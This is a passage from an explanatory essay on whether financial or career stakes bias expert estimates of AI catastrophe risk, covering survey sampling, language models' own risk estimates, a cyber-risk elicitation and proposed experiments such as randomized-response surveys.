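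Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 40 put the risk at 30% and 60 put it at 5%. Their average is 15%. If half of the more worried group resigns, the average of those who stay drops to about 11%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the company's shares also rose sharply that year, someone comparing the two averages might wrongly conclude that money had made the staff complacent.

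Survey results also depend on who responds. For the 2024 edition, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others, they could have made up 51% of the respondents but only 34% of those invited. If they were half as likely, they would have made up 68% of those invited.

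AI Impacts' sample probably also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the venues the survey drew names from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Expecting rapid progress could make someone more or less worried about catastrophe, so an analyst who knows of this possible bias still can't tell which way to correct the estimate.

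The Harvard audience's average of 50.5% was about three times that of the AI researchers, which shows how much samples can differ. The study names the audience's decision to attend as one likely reason, but the surveys differed in other ways too. The Harvard question added a phrase about AI development continuing "unimpeded", respondents chose from bands instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

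Palisade's interviews have similar limitations. It recruited participants through its own contacts, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and Palisade acknowledges that the sample is not representative.

### Asking language models

A language model owns no shares and has no career to protect, so its estimate might seem free of outside stakes. In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' 2023 question to 241 models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. The models' median estimate was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%. The middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, and the standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of the researchers'.

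This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is correct, because the models learned from much of the same text. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and the published answers to this question may have been in their training data. If the people who write about AI risk are biased, a model can reproduce their bias without having any stake in the answer. Suppose the evidence supports 6%, but three-quarters of the estimates in the training text are 14% because of motivated bias, and the rest are 6%. A model that reproduces the average will give 12%.

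Developers also train their models to answer in ways they prefer. A company might prefer a low number that reassures customers or a moderate one that sounds responsible. Kauk found somewhat higher estimates from Chinese developers' models than from American ones, but when he tested all regions together, the differences could have been due to chance. Even a clear difference could come from the training text rather than the developers' interests.

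The typical estimate rose with the price of the model, from 7.0% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Price roughly indicates ability, so the more capable models may have weighed the arguments better, or they may have absorbed more of what people worried about AI have written. More reasoning barely changed the models' best estimates, but it raised the upper ends of their ranges.

The models also differed from human experts on the most likely cause of a catastrophe. On average, a model gave loss of control over AI as the cause in 88% of its answers and almost never gave malicious use. In the Cybernews survey, 37.9% of researchers considered malicious use the main danger of the next ten years, more than chose any other danger. The questions were different, since malicious use could be the main danger over a decade without being the most likely route to extinction. Still, it would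 be a mistake to treat the models' agreement as a summary of expert opinion.

Murray and colleagues had already compared a model with people on a narrower task. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and asked it for the same estimates as their human panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%, which led to a lower total risk. The experts may have exaggerated, or the model's estimates may have been too low, and an analyst can't tell which without the true values.

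The model also made errors that a stake in the outcome would not explain. It sometimes estimated that an AI system would help attackers less if it could solve a harder task, even though Murray and colleagues had specified that such a system could also solve all the easier ones. Similar inconsistencies in a human expert's answers are therefore poor evidence of motivational bias.

Language models are more useful for experiments than as neutral judges. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see how much its answer depends on them. Telling a model to answer as a shareholder would be less informative about bias in people, because it would show how the model portrays shareholders, which may differ from how owning shares affects an expert.

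### Applying the tests for motive

The tests for separating a motive from a prior belief give limited results on these data.

| Data | What they can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' surveys | Whether the wording affects answers, and how successive samples differ | Whether a person's estimate changed after she acquired a stake |
| The cyber-risk elicitation | Whether an expert's answers contradict the baseline or each other | Whether experts with different stakes lean in different directions |
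| The Forecasting Research Institute's panel | How accurate people are on questions with known outcomes | Whether they are biased about a catastrophe that has not happened |

AI Impacts has made anonymous responses from the 2023 survey public, but researchers who reanalyse them can't find out who later joined a company or received shares. The most informative test follows people from before they have a stake, so a survey would have to keep confidential identifiers and question the same researchers every year. PhD students would be a good group to start with, because many have yet to choose between universities and companies.

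If an expert in the cyber-risk elicitation moved toward the group in the second round, she may have learned something or may have wanted to fit in. A third, confidential round would help separate these explanations, since an expert who only wanted to fit in could return to her original number. With only nine experts, however, the analyst could examine individual cases but not draw conclusions about employers.

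The institute's panel is the best suited to comparing errors on questions where people do and don't have a stake, because it asks for specific predictions and later measures their accuracy. If employees of AI companies overestimated those companies' revenue but made unbiased predictions about unrelated matters, that would suggest motivational bias, unless people with no stake had misunderstood the market in the same way.

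The panel's forecasts also show that wide disagreement alone is not evidence of motive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of its experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. They disagreed this much even though mathematicians can check a proof and few of the experts would lose much if AI failed to produce one.

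Reporting distortion is easier to test for. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) records. This is one person's account, and choosing milder words is not the same as stating a lower probability. A survey could measure the difference without exposing anyone. Each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether she puts the risk above 10%. If 70% say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin, and the other 20% come from the half who answered truthfully. The true share is therefore about

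0.20 / 0.50 = 40%

If only 25% of the same employees said yes when asked by name, some of them were probably hiding their beliefs.

### Varying the stake

None of these studies assigned stakes at random. The Harvard study compared people's estimates before and after a public event, which can show whether they changed their minds but not whether a financial interest would have changed their estimates. The experiments that come closest involved wheat prices, lawsuits and forensic psychologists rather than AI.

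Researchers could run such an experiment on AI risk fairly cheaply. They could recruit people with some knowledge of AI, record their estimates, and then give half of them shares in AI companies and the other half shares of equal value in unrelated companies. After six months of ordinary reading, everyone would estimate the risk again. If the AI shareholders' estimates fell further than the other group's, ownership caused the difference, although it might have done so by leading them to read more about AI. The researchers could check this by recording what both groups read.

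Researchers could also vary who experts think hired them, as in the study of forensic psychologists. All the experts would receive the same evidence about an AI system, but some would believe that its developer had hired them and others that a campaign group had. This would test a client's influence more directly than comparing people who chose their own employers. Neither experiment could measure the accuracy of the experts' estimates of catastrophe, but both could measure how much having a stake changed those estimates.
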